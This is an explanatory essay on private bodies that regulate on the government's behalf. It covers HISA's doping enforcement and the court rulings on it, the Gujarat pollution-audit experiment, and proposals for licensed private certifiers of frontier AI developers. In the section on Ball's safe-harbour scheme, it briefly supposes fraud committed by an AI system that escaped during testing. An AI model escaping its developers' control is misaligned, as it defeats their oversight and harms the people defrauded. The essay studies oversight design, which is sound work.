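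HISA contracts out its doping enforcement to another private organisation, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, which tests horses without notice, investigates and brings charges. According to *Off to the Races* (2026), an overview by the law firm FBT Gibbons, a trainer can be guilty because of what a sample contains, even without knowing that the horse had been exposed to it. Someone who contests a charge goes first to an arbitrator, whom HISA and the unit choose together, and then to an administrative law judge at the FTC, who considers the case afresh. The FTC's commissioners may then review the judge's decision, and after that the accused can go to a federal court. A suspension stays in force throughout unless the judge or the commissioners pause it.

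One veterinarian still had two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer two weeks after the ban took effect, and HISA's investigators found them in a search. HISA did not dispute that he had bought the substance long before the ban and had not tried to use it on a horse. He still received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice. The administrative law judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to review it.

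### The horseshoe rule and the first ruling

Under the 2020 act, HISA wrote the rules and sent them to the FTC, which had to approve any rule consistent with the act and with rules it had already approved. When people objected to HISA's proposed limits on horseshoes in races, the FTC told them it had no power to question HISA's policy.

In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held the act unconstitutional because it gave a private company the final say over federal rules. Within weeks, Congress amended the act to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" HISA's rules, so the FTC could now replace the horseshoe rule with one of its own.

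Congress took the wording from the law on stockbrokers. A private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), regulates brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can rewrite FINRA's rules. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have since accepted HISA's rulemaking role. The horsemen's associations objected that a rule could bind them while the FTC was still deciding how to change it. Judge Duncan replied that the FTC could adopt a rule delaying HISA's new rules until it had finished reviewing them. His answer relies on a power the FTC might use rather than on anything it had done.

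### Who enforces the rules

The courts disagree about enforcement. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, upheld the entire amended act. The Fifth Circuit struck down HISA's enforcement powers in July 2024. Two months later the Eighth Circuit, hearing a case from Arkansas and Iowa, sided with the Sixth, with one judge dissenting.

The Fifth Circuit's argument is mainly that FTC review comes too late. HISA decides whom to investigate, what records to demand, which premises to search and whom to charge without asking the FTC. A later reversal cannot undo the search. By then, Duncan wrote, "the horse was already out of the barn", and many people settle before any public official considers their case. He compared HISA to a club of car enthusiasts whom a city lets stop and fine speeding drivers. The club is enforcing the speed limit even if the mayor can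 cancel a fine.

He also compared HISA with FINRA. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement from FINRA, withdraw its recognition and remove its directors for cause. The FTC has none of these powers over HISA. The act also lets HISA sue in federal court, without the FTC's permission, to stop a violation. HISA had not used this power as of December 2025, according to the Sixth Circuit.

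The government answers that the FTC controls enforcement both before and after HISA acts. The FTC approves the rules on searches, subpoenas and hearings, and can change them, and it can examine any penalty afresh. Sauer and colleagues give the example of HISA's limit on how often a jockey may strike a horse. If HISA reviews a video of the race and finds a violation, an FTC judge can watch the same video and reach a different conclusion. They argue that HISA has then, in effect, only made a recommendation.

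The example helps the government because the horsemen brought a facial challenge. They had to show that the enforcement provisions were invalid in every situation, not just in their own cases, so the government needed only one situation in which HISA's enforcement was lawful. Duncan held that the unlawful part was HISA's independent power to enforce, which exists however a particular case turns out. That answer is coherent, but it leads him to strike down the review of race videos along with the searching of trailers. A narrower ruling might have addressed only the searches.

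The Sixth Circuit's position has a different weakness. In 2023 the court reasoned that the FTC could restrain HISA by writing more rules, for example against overbroad subpoenas. Duncan replied that the act gives HISA the power to investigate, and that the FTC cannot take that power away by rule. Even if the Sixth Circuit is right about the law, such rules protect nobody until the FTC writes them.

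### The Supreme Court sends the cases back

The Supreme Court put the Fifth Circuit's 2024 ruling on hold while it decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, another case about a private body. American telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises communications services for people and places that would otherwise lack them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much they pay, using financial projections from a private non-profit company.

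In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that the FCC's arrangement with the company was lawful. The FCC appointed the company's board and approved its budget. The company had to follow the FCC's rules, and its projections had no effect until the FCC had a chance to review and revise them. Three days later the Court cancelled the three appeals courts' judgments on HISA and told each court to reconsider its case in light of this decision.

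These orders left open which court had been right. HISA (2025) welcomed them for preserving "the status quo". In *Q&A With Lucinda Finley*, published by the racing newspaper TDN, the legal expert called the new FCC decision "a slam dunk" for HISA's role in proposing rules. The decision was much less decisive about enforcement, because the company in that case did not search anyone's property or suspend anyone from work.

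Both courts that have ruled since then reached the same result as before. The Sixth Circuit upheld the act in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC's control over the rules and its power to review penalties made HISA sufficiently subordinate. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit declared the enforcement provisions unconstitutional but suspended the effect of its decision, so HISA continued to operate in Texas and Mississippi. Other litigation kept its rules from being enforced in Louisiana and West Virginia. The Eighth Circuit had not issued a new decision by July.

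Oklahoma and its allies have asked the Supreme Court to review their defeat in the Sixth Circuit, and the government and HISA have asked it to review their defeat in the Fifth. On 28 August the government advised the court to take the Fifth Circuit case and put Oklahoma's on hold. At that point the court had not agreed to hear either case.

Churchill Downs, the racetrack company that owns the Kentucky Derby, won a challenge to HISA's fees without having to show that HISA's structure was unconstitutional. HISA had based its fees partly on prize money, so it charged tracks with rich races more. The company sued after receiving a bill of roughly $2 million, and in April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky held that the formula was arbitrary under the law that governs federal agencies' decisions. HISA has since changed to a fee for each horse that starts a race.

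### Expelling a stockbroker

FINRA has also had to defend its enforcement in court, although its overseer has far more control over it than HISA's does over HISA. Almost every American broker that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

FINRA had ordered Alpine Securities to stop certain practices, including charging customers unreasonable fees. It then accused Alpine of breaking the order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track procedure to expel it. If FINRA's hearing officer ruled against Alpine, the expulsion would take effect immediately. Alpine could ask the SEC to review the case from scratch, but it might have no customers left by the time the SEC decided.

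In *Alpine Securities Corporation v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Alpine would probably win its argument that letting FINRA expel it before SEC review was an unlawful private delegation. The court barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had passed. It let the fast-track hearing continue and did not rule that FINRA's other powers were unlawful. One judge would have stopped the hearing too.

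*Alpine* suggests a limited fix for HISA. Congress could require an FTC judge to approve a suspension before it begins. This would have let the veterinarian keep working while the judge considered his case, but it would not satisfy the Fifth Circuit, which also objects to a private body conducting investigations and searches.

Delay also has drawbacks. If a broker is overcharging its customers, they may keep paying until the SEC finishes its review, and a trainer who drugs horses could go on racing them. In urgent cases, the agency should probably make a very fast public decision, and it needs enough staff to do so.

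### A last word that nobody uses

Despite their differences, the courts ask much the same question: can a public agency review, change and stop what the private body does, and can it act before harm is done? They mostly judge this by the agency's legal powers, and do not usually measure how often the agency uses them or whether its staff understand the subject well enough to disagree with the private body.

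A scheme can therefore be lawful and still leave nobody answerable. The FAA could have rejected any finding by Boeing's engineers about the 737 MAX, so that arrangement would probably pass the test. But it did not know enough about the flight-control software to object. The FTC could similarly come to depend on HISA's knowledge of horses. Reason Foundation's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*, a legal brief against HISA, calls the authority "an unaccountable agency".

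The doctrine is also better at catching excessive enforcement than neglect. A person HISA suspends can appeal to the FTC, but if HISA ignores evidence of doping, the act gives the FTC no power to order an investigation or bring the charge itself. In most of the failures at other delegated regulators, the regulator was too lenient, so the doctrine would have done little for the people harmed.

The government's lack of control over HISA's board helped HISA in court. A Texas racetrack argued that the directors use public power and should therefore be appointed like federal officials. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because the government neither founded HISA nor appoints its directors, whereas the SEC appoints the members of the board that oversees company auditors. The racetrack warned that Congress could then avoid the rules on appointments by giving power to a private company. Duncan answered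 that the nondelegation doctrine prevents this, since the company must still work under an agency. But the doctrine will do little to prevent it if courts accept supervision that exists mainly on paper.

Formal control still has some value. Judges are poorly placed to decide how vigorously an agency should supervise racing, and an agency with clear powers cannot say that a failure was somebody else's responsibility. The FTC made HISA modify some proposed rules in 2022, before Congress gave the FTC the power to rewrite them. Formal control also gives critics somewhere to complain. In September 2026 Churchill Downs asked the FTC to examine HISA's governance, transparency and technology controls, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*. That complaint would become accountability in Bovens's sense only if the FTC answered it.

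### If Congress licensed certifiers

If Congress required every developer of powerful AI systems to obtain a certificate from a licensed private certifier, and let the certifiers write the standards they enforced, the licensing agency would need to review those standards before they became binding and be able to change them for policy reasons. Letting the agency check only whether the standards were consistent with the act would repeat Congress's mistake of 2020. The agency would also need to be able to review the refusal of a certificate before it took effect, because a refusal could keep a developer's product off the market, much as expulsion would have closed Alpine. Private searches and subpoenas would raise the Fifth Circuit's objection unless the agency approved them first. A certifier controlled by some of the developers would revive the problem in *Carter Coal*, because they could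 use it against their competitors. HISA overcame a similar objection partly because the act bars people with financial interests in covered horses from its board. A voluntary certificate would raise far fewer difficulties, since a developer could refuse to take part.

States face different rules because the federal doctrine rests on how the United States Constitution divides power within the national government. State courts apply their own constitutions to state laws. Texas is comparatively strict. In 1997 its supreme court struck down the powers of a private foundation that charged cotton growers for eradicating boll weevils. The court listed eight factors, including whether a public body meaningfully reviews the private body's actions and whether the private body has a financial interest in them. Other states may accept much looser supervision. But the federal guarantee of due process,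 on which *Carter Coal* also relied, binds every state, so a state that let some companies set binding rules for their competitors could still face a challenge under the United States Constitution.

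## The Gujarat pollution audits: an experiment in who picks and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists tested whether private auditors report factory pollution truthfully. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes their two-year experiment in two industrial regions. Half the factories continued to choose and pay their auditors, and the other half could no longer do either.

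### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court concluded that the board's inspections were not working and ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit as well. Each plant hired a private audit firm. The firm's staff had to visit the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the board.

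The rules looked strict. Each audit team had to renew its certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and it could close a plant that filed no report and cut off its water and electricity.

Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to end the audits because the board was not following them up, and lost.

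### Four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were small or medium-sized textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
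- A central pool, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever it reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

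Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants still audited under the old system. Their auditors had no warning of these checks, and the board never saw the results.

### How a repeat measurement exposes a lie

A single mismatch between an auditor's reading and a checker's proves little, because emissions change from day to day and instruments are imperfect. But honest mistakes should be too high about as often as too low. Suppose the legal limit for dust is 150 and three chimneys really emit 90, 160 and 240. A clumsy but honest auditor might report 105, 150 and 250, while an auditor who has agreed to pass all three might report 135, 140 and 145.

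In the ordinary audits, auditors put 73 per cent of their dust readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The checkers found only 19 per cent of readings in that range and 59 per cent above the limit, compared with 7 per cent above it in the audits.

The checkers did not find the same cluster, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass or officials had set the limit at a level that suited industry. Auditors' reports came much closer to the checkers' results under the new system, even though plants there also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. Incompetence was not the main cause either, since some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one.

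The table shows the approximate shares that the researchers' estimates imply. The first three rows cover all the pollutants they compared.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to checkers | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
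| Dust readings just below the limit, according to checkers | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 per cent. The last two rows show that some auditors still invented convenient numbers, even though they knew someone might check.

### The dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. On average it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, puts the fall at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but the original paper reports it only in standard deviations.

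Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For one common measure of organic waste, a fall of that size is about 60 milligrams per litre. The average at plants whose waste water received no further treatment was 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. A plant could therefore improve a lot and still break the law, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

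The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, probably because the board was far more likely to punish them severely. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or a disconnection order over 70 per cent of the time, compared with under 10 per cent for plants that exceeded the limit by less than half. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. The board's threats were credible because it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Plants would have had little reason to change if the regulator had never acted on the reports.

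Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They add that two years may be too short to show the long-run effect, which could change if, for example, checkers and auditors began to collude. The new system also did nothing about plants that avoided the audit. In both groups, roughly three in ten plants filed no report in a given year. Some said the rules did not apply to them, but the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants also stayed away.

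### Which change made the difference

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore does not show that random assignment or a central fund would work alone, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A plant that can still pick its auditor can pick a lenient one, even if the fee is fixed. Random assignment would not stop an auditor whom nobody checks from making up readings without visiting the plant.

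Weaker evidence suggests that checking and accuracy pay both helped. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, after falling through the previous year. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if a checker had recently visited one of their clients. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because an honest audit cost about 26,000 rupees more than an invented one and the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher than the old price.

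The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that it took a long and expensive experiment to show that independent auditors do better than auditors chosen by the firms they check. The blogger called the old system a "straw-man" and noted that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. But the old system is much the same as the one under which TÜV Rheinland certified breast implants and accountancy firms still audit listed companies. The direction of the result was predictable, but the size of the effect was not obvious, nor was it certain that plants would pollute less.

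Factory labour audits give some idea of what happens when only the payer changes. Global brands hire auditing companies to check their suppliers for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and locked fire exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Every factory was audited at least twice, so they could compare results for the same factory under different conditions. Auditors reported about 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5.

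The difference is in the expected direction but much smaller than in Gujarat. The two studies measure different things, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid did not usually control the audit. Changing who pays may achieve fairly little if the factory could not choose its auditor anyway.

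The make-up of the audit team mattered about as much as who paid:

- Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer violations.
- All-female teams reported about a third of a violation more per audit than all-male teams, and mixed teams reported nearly half a violation more.
- A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one violation more than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Graduate degrees made no clear difference.

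Short and colleagues had no repeat measurements, so they could not tell which audits were right. A well-trained team may notice real dangers that others miss, or it may record more trivial ones. The auditing company also did not assign teams at random, although it said it chose them mainly for language skills and availability. The results support rotating auditors and training them better, but they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

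### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012. The High Court had created the audits, so it had to approve any change, and it did not do so until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed price. In April 2020 the board was still allotting auditors "through randomization", according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

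The board did not adopt the repeat measurements. 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still only reading the audit reports and sent nobody back to the plants. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been responsible. Without repeat measurements, the board cannot easily tell whether its auditors are still as honest as they were in the experiment.

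India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 reports from the reformed scheme. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, notes that some of the auditors' readings did not match the board's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. It concludes that the scheme's purpose was "defeated", mainly because the reports omitted important data and were not public. The sample included power stations and refineries, so the findings reveal little about small textile plants. The board was clearly short of staff. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts, although the number of industrial permits it supervised had more than tripled in about a decade.

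Other states showed interest but did not follow. Odisha's pollution board promised in a circular (OSPCB 2017) to choose auditors at random and pay them, while plants would pay the board a fixed fee. According to 3ie, Odisha had not put the plan into practice by 2019.

India's Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), have since made random assignment a national requirement, but they leave the fee and payment method to later guidelines. The rules also let auditors take on audits assigned by the company running the project, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. In June 2026 the government described the audits as mandatory for industry,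 according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

### Could the same system work for AI?

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing AI, argues that having a regulator choose the auditors or a central fund pay them would bring significant benefits. Both ideas would be fairly easy to apply to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. A regulator could charge each developer a fixed levy, appoint the auditor and pay it enough to do the work properly.

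Random assignment would add less. In the experiment's second year, 34 audit firms shared hundreds of plants, so an auditor could usually risk upsetting one of them. If there are only a few leading developers and qualified auditors, each auditor will keep meeting the same companies, and its staff may hope to work for them. Auditors also need time to understand a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's books, but evidence from the labour audits suggests that returning auditors report less. A fixed term of a few years might be a reasonable compromise if another competent auditor is available afterwards.

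A shortage of auditors would also make it harder to punish a bad one. More auditors wanted to join the Gujarat experiment than it could use, so the board could have dropped the least accurate. An AI regulator with few auditors to choose from might have to keep one it did not trust. It would also need checkers who did not compete with the auditors for work. Engineering colleges filled that role in Gujarat, and a public laboratory might be the best candidate for AI.

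Measurement is the hardest part to transfer to AI audits. Two teams can measure the dust from a chimney by the same method, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. A second team could still rerun an auditor's tests on a saved copy of the model. That would expose invented results or skipped tests, which were much of the problem in Gujarat, but it would not show whether the tests covered the right dangers.

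Paying AI auditors more when their findings match a checker's would probably be a mistake, at least for now, because two competent teams could honestly disagree about a model's risks. The auditor would have a reason to copy the checker's usual tests and leave out a new one that might find something worse. A flat fee would be safer, with penalties for faking or omitting the agreed work.

Repeat checks are still worth having, but an overseer will be tempted to drop them. Gujarat's board could use software to assign auditors at random, whereas someone had to visit a plant for every repeat measurement. Checking an AI audit would require scarce experts, computing power and access to the model. A government that wants such checks should fund them from the start and give the checkers a legal right to that access.

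## The proposal to license private regulators of AI

The best-known proposal for private regulation of AI would require each company to hire a government-licensed regulator but let the company choose which one, whereas Gujarat's pollution board took the choice of auditor away from factories. Clark and Hadfield (2020) called this a regulatory market in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. When they first circulated the paper in December 2019, Jack Clark worked at OpenAI and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was affiliated with it. Clark later co-founded Anthropic. Such a scheme would cover both companies.

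### Two deficits and a market

The revised *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) bases its argument on two deficits. The technical deficit is that legislators and officials know much less about AI than its developers do, so they struggle to turn public demand for safety into workable requirements before the technology changes again. The democratic deficit arises when governments respond by leaving the requirements to companies or industry standards bodies, because private people then make decisions that voters ought to control.

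The final version of *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 international document in which engineers offered statistical measures of bias in AI. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as unlawful discrimination, and elected politicians can change the law if they disagree.

A regulatory market is supposed to fix both deficits, in five steps:

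1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence to regulate, and have to show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the field must hire one of the licensed regulators and follow its requirements, though it can switch to another.
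4. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They are not meant to compete on quality, because the licence sets the standard they must all reach.
5. The government audits the results and can suspend, restrict or withdraw a licence.

The main purpose of a market for private regulators is to attract investment in oversight. AI companies spend billions making their systems more capable, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies could ever build monitoring tools that keep up. If every developer had to buy oversight, engineers could leave the AI companies, start regulatory firms and raise money from investors.

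A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries with different goals, so that a developer could satisfy them all through one organisation. There is a precedent in medical devices, where Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by an approved private auditor. According to Clark and Hadfield, the number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Manufacturers evidently prefer one audit to five, but these figures don't measure whether the devices became safer.

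### The drone example

Clark and Hadfield applied their proposal to commercial drones as an example. The software that interprets a drone's camera images is vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes tiny changes to its input. In one demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and image-recognition software classified it as a gibbon with near certainty.

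A public agency, perhaps the national aviation regulator or a city government, would set a limit on how often such attacks succeed against drones in service. Companies that make drones, fly them or supply their software would have to hire a licensed regulator, which might test each model with attacks the developer had never seen. The agency would audit the regulator, collect data from it and perhaps attack some systems itself. It could also cap each regulator's share of the market and make regulators hand over a client's test results when the client leaves, so that clients can switch easily.

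Each relationship in this chain supplies a different kind of accountability:

- **Voters and the agency.** The public can influence how much risk is acceptable, because an agency under elected politicians sets the limit.
- **The agency and the private regulator.** The regulator must show that its methods work, and can lose its licence if they do not.
- **The private regulator and the drone company.** The company must open its models and data to inspection and correct what the regulator finds.
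- **The drone company and its choice of regulator.** The regulator has to justify its costs and delays to a client that could leave. This discourages needless bureaucracy, but it also lets the client punish strictness.

Clark and Hadfield criticise American law for shielding credit rating agencies from lawsuits, but their scheme for regulating drones gives a person injured by a drone no right to claim against the private regulator.

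### Voluntary versions with legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the American policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer that met one body's standards and passed its yearly audit would be rewarded with a safe harbour, meaning that people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue it for compensation. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a system that escaped during testing.

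Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. Someone cheated over the telephone cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks it unreasonable to hold a developer responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose technology. He also fears that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise set the first safety standards through lawsuits. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a developer can train a model to refuse to help with a fraud, which a telephone company cannot make a telephone do.

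Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was then a fellow, promotes a similar scheme and calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the scheme in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government sets the outcomes, licensed organisations compete to verify them, and developers opt in for a trusted signal and greater legal clarity. *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, cites an Ohio bill that would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise.

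| | Clark and Hadfield | Ball | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who decides what is safe enough? | Government | Mostly the private bodies | Government |
| What does a developer gain? | It meets its legal obligation | Immunity from claims over misuse by others | A trusted signal and a stronger defence in court |

Legal protection encourages developers to join voluntarily, but it makes it harder for people they harm to get compensation. Under Ball's safe harbour, the victim of a fraud committed with a certified model could usually sue only the fraudster, who may be abroad or have no money. A rebuttable presumption is milder, but the claimant would need evidence of carelessness, which the company probably holds. Ball would consider limiting the safe harbour to harms below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Developers could then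 still be sued after a disaster, but the limit would not help victims of smaller harms.

### When it pays a certifier to be strict

All three versions need private certifiers that will sometimes fail a paying client. Suppose leniency earns a certifier a benefit *B*, mostly by keeping clients that would otherwise leave. The overseer detects leniency with probability *p*, imposes a fine *F* and withdraws a licence worth *L* in future profits. A certifier that cares only about money stays strict if

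*p* × (*F* + *L*) > *B*.

Suppose a certifier expects to earn $9 million in profit over the life of its licence. If it is caught being lenient, it loses the licence and pays a $3 million fine. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, leniency has an expected cost of 0.2 × $12 million, or $2.4 million. Now one client threatens to leave unless it gets an easy pass. If the certifier has 30 equal clients, losing one would cost it $0.3 million, so it does better to refuse. If it has only three, losing one would cost $3 million, so leniency pays unless the overseer can raise the chance of detection above 25 per cent.

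If withdrawing the licence would leave the overseer with no other certifier, and everyone knows the overseer will not withdraw it, the fine is the only remaining deterrent.

| | Gain from leniency | Expected cost if the licence is at risk | Expected cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 equal clients | $0.3 million | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
| 3 equal clients | $3 million | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |

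With three clients and a safe licence, even certain detection would cost the certifier only $3 million, exactly what it gained.

The most advanced AI looks much more like the second row. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five leading developers, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small and at risk of depending financially on the companies they evaluate. Hadfield and Clark accept that a competitive market is hard to sustain with only two or three developers.

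Having many clients does not protect a certifier if they can all leave together. If a lenient rival opened and all 30 threatened to move, the certifier could lose its whole $9 million, and the overseer would need to detect leniency more than three-quarters of the time. Competition tends to reward leniency, but it can raise standards if developers want a certificate that customers respect, or if the overseer measures results well enough that a certifier can cut its price only by working more efficiently. Hadfield and Clark add that rivals have a reason to expose one another's cheating.

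Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, show how this can happen. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead, while American regulators wrote the ratings of a few approved agencies into many financial rules. Clark and Hadfield cite evidence that Standard & Poor's, after errors damaged its reputation, won back business by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Before the 2008 crash, the agencies rated many mortgage securities as extremely safe. By then, regulators could hardly make a credible threat to withdraw an agency's approval, because so many rules depended on its ratings.

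Clark and Hadfield concluded that governments should preserve competition and be able to carry out their threats. They were more hopeful about the Legal Services Board's supervision of lawyers' regulators in England and Wales, though they wrote years before Axiom Ince and SSB Law collapsed. But they noted that there was little competition because lawyers could not easily switch regulators.

Ball's proposal includes a stronger deterrent. If the commission withdrew a private body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose the safe harbour, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a body known for leniency, since a disaster caused by another developer it had certified could expose them to lawsuits too. This should reduce what a certifier gains by being lenient. But the rule also makes a licence harder to withdraw, because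 if most of the industry had chosen the same body, the commission would have to end protection for all of those developers at once.

### Paying regulators to stay vigilant

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to study how a government could pay private regulators so that they invest in good detection. In their model, good detection costs a regulator more than poor detection. AI companies see which kind of detection they face, then decide whether to skip safety work.

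Paying a regulator a bounty for every unsafe company it catches fails as an incentive, because a good regulator deters companies from being unsafe and so has none to catch. It spends money but earns no bounties, so it eventually stops investing, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues recommend what they call a vigilant incentive. The government pays every regulator, but takes the money back if an unsafe company gets past it. Call the payment *g* and set the extra cost of good detection at 1. A good regulator deters the companies and keeps *g* − 1. A poor one faces two competing companies that both cut corners, and it keeps the payment only if it happens to catch both. If it catches each with probability *q*, it expects *g* × *q*². Investing is therefore worthwhile when

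*g* > 1 / (1 − *q*²).

If a poor regulator catches no unsafe companies, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good detection. If it catches half of them, the payment must exceed 1.33, because the regulator will keep the money by luck a quarter of the time. In simulations with a payment of 1.2 and poor regulators that caught no unsafe companies, many regulators invested in good detection, though not all.

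These results depend on generous assumptions. In the model, the government eventually discovers every unsafe company that a regulator misses. If it discovered only one in five, then by the same reasoning the payment would have to be five times as large. The model also matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose, although Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators likely to judge them favourably. It has 50 regulators and 50 companies, many more companies than the handful of leading AI developers.

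They also compared the market with a government that regulates directly and always uses good detection. The government deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies down when the risks were too low to justify it. The market did better overall because private regulators stopped investing where they could not deter companies, which was often in these low-risk cases. This result depends partly on the assumption that a government can never scale back its detection. The market's advantage would also shrink for the most dangerous systems, because excessive regulation matters little in the model once the potential harm to outsiders is large enough. The model may therefore support direct regulation more than a private market for catastrophic risks.

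Later research has not filled the main gap. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation? (2025)*, another game-theory study of developers, users and regulators, lists competition between regulatory agencies as still to be modelled.

### Can the overseer judge the certifiers?

Officials who do not understand AI well enough to regulate its developers may not understand it well enough to oversee private regulators either. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need more technical experts, but argue that the job becomes smaller because an agency might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This argument works well for drones or hiring software, but there are only about five leading AI developers, so the agency could end up overseeing as many private regulators as developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run assessment could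 be faster and more independent at this scale.

Measurement is a harder problem, because an agency can count successful attacks on drones but can't wait for biological weapons to be made so that it can count them. Hadfield and Clark's 2026 example is a market for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. A group of experts would license testing companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model does not make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence, and might later replace that standard with specific measurements. Until then, they would have to judge the testers' methods, and so do much of the technical work the market was supposed to take over.

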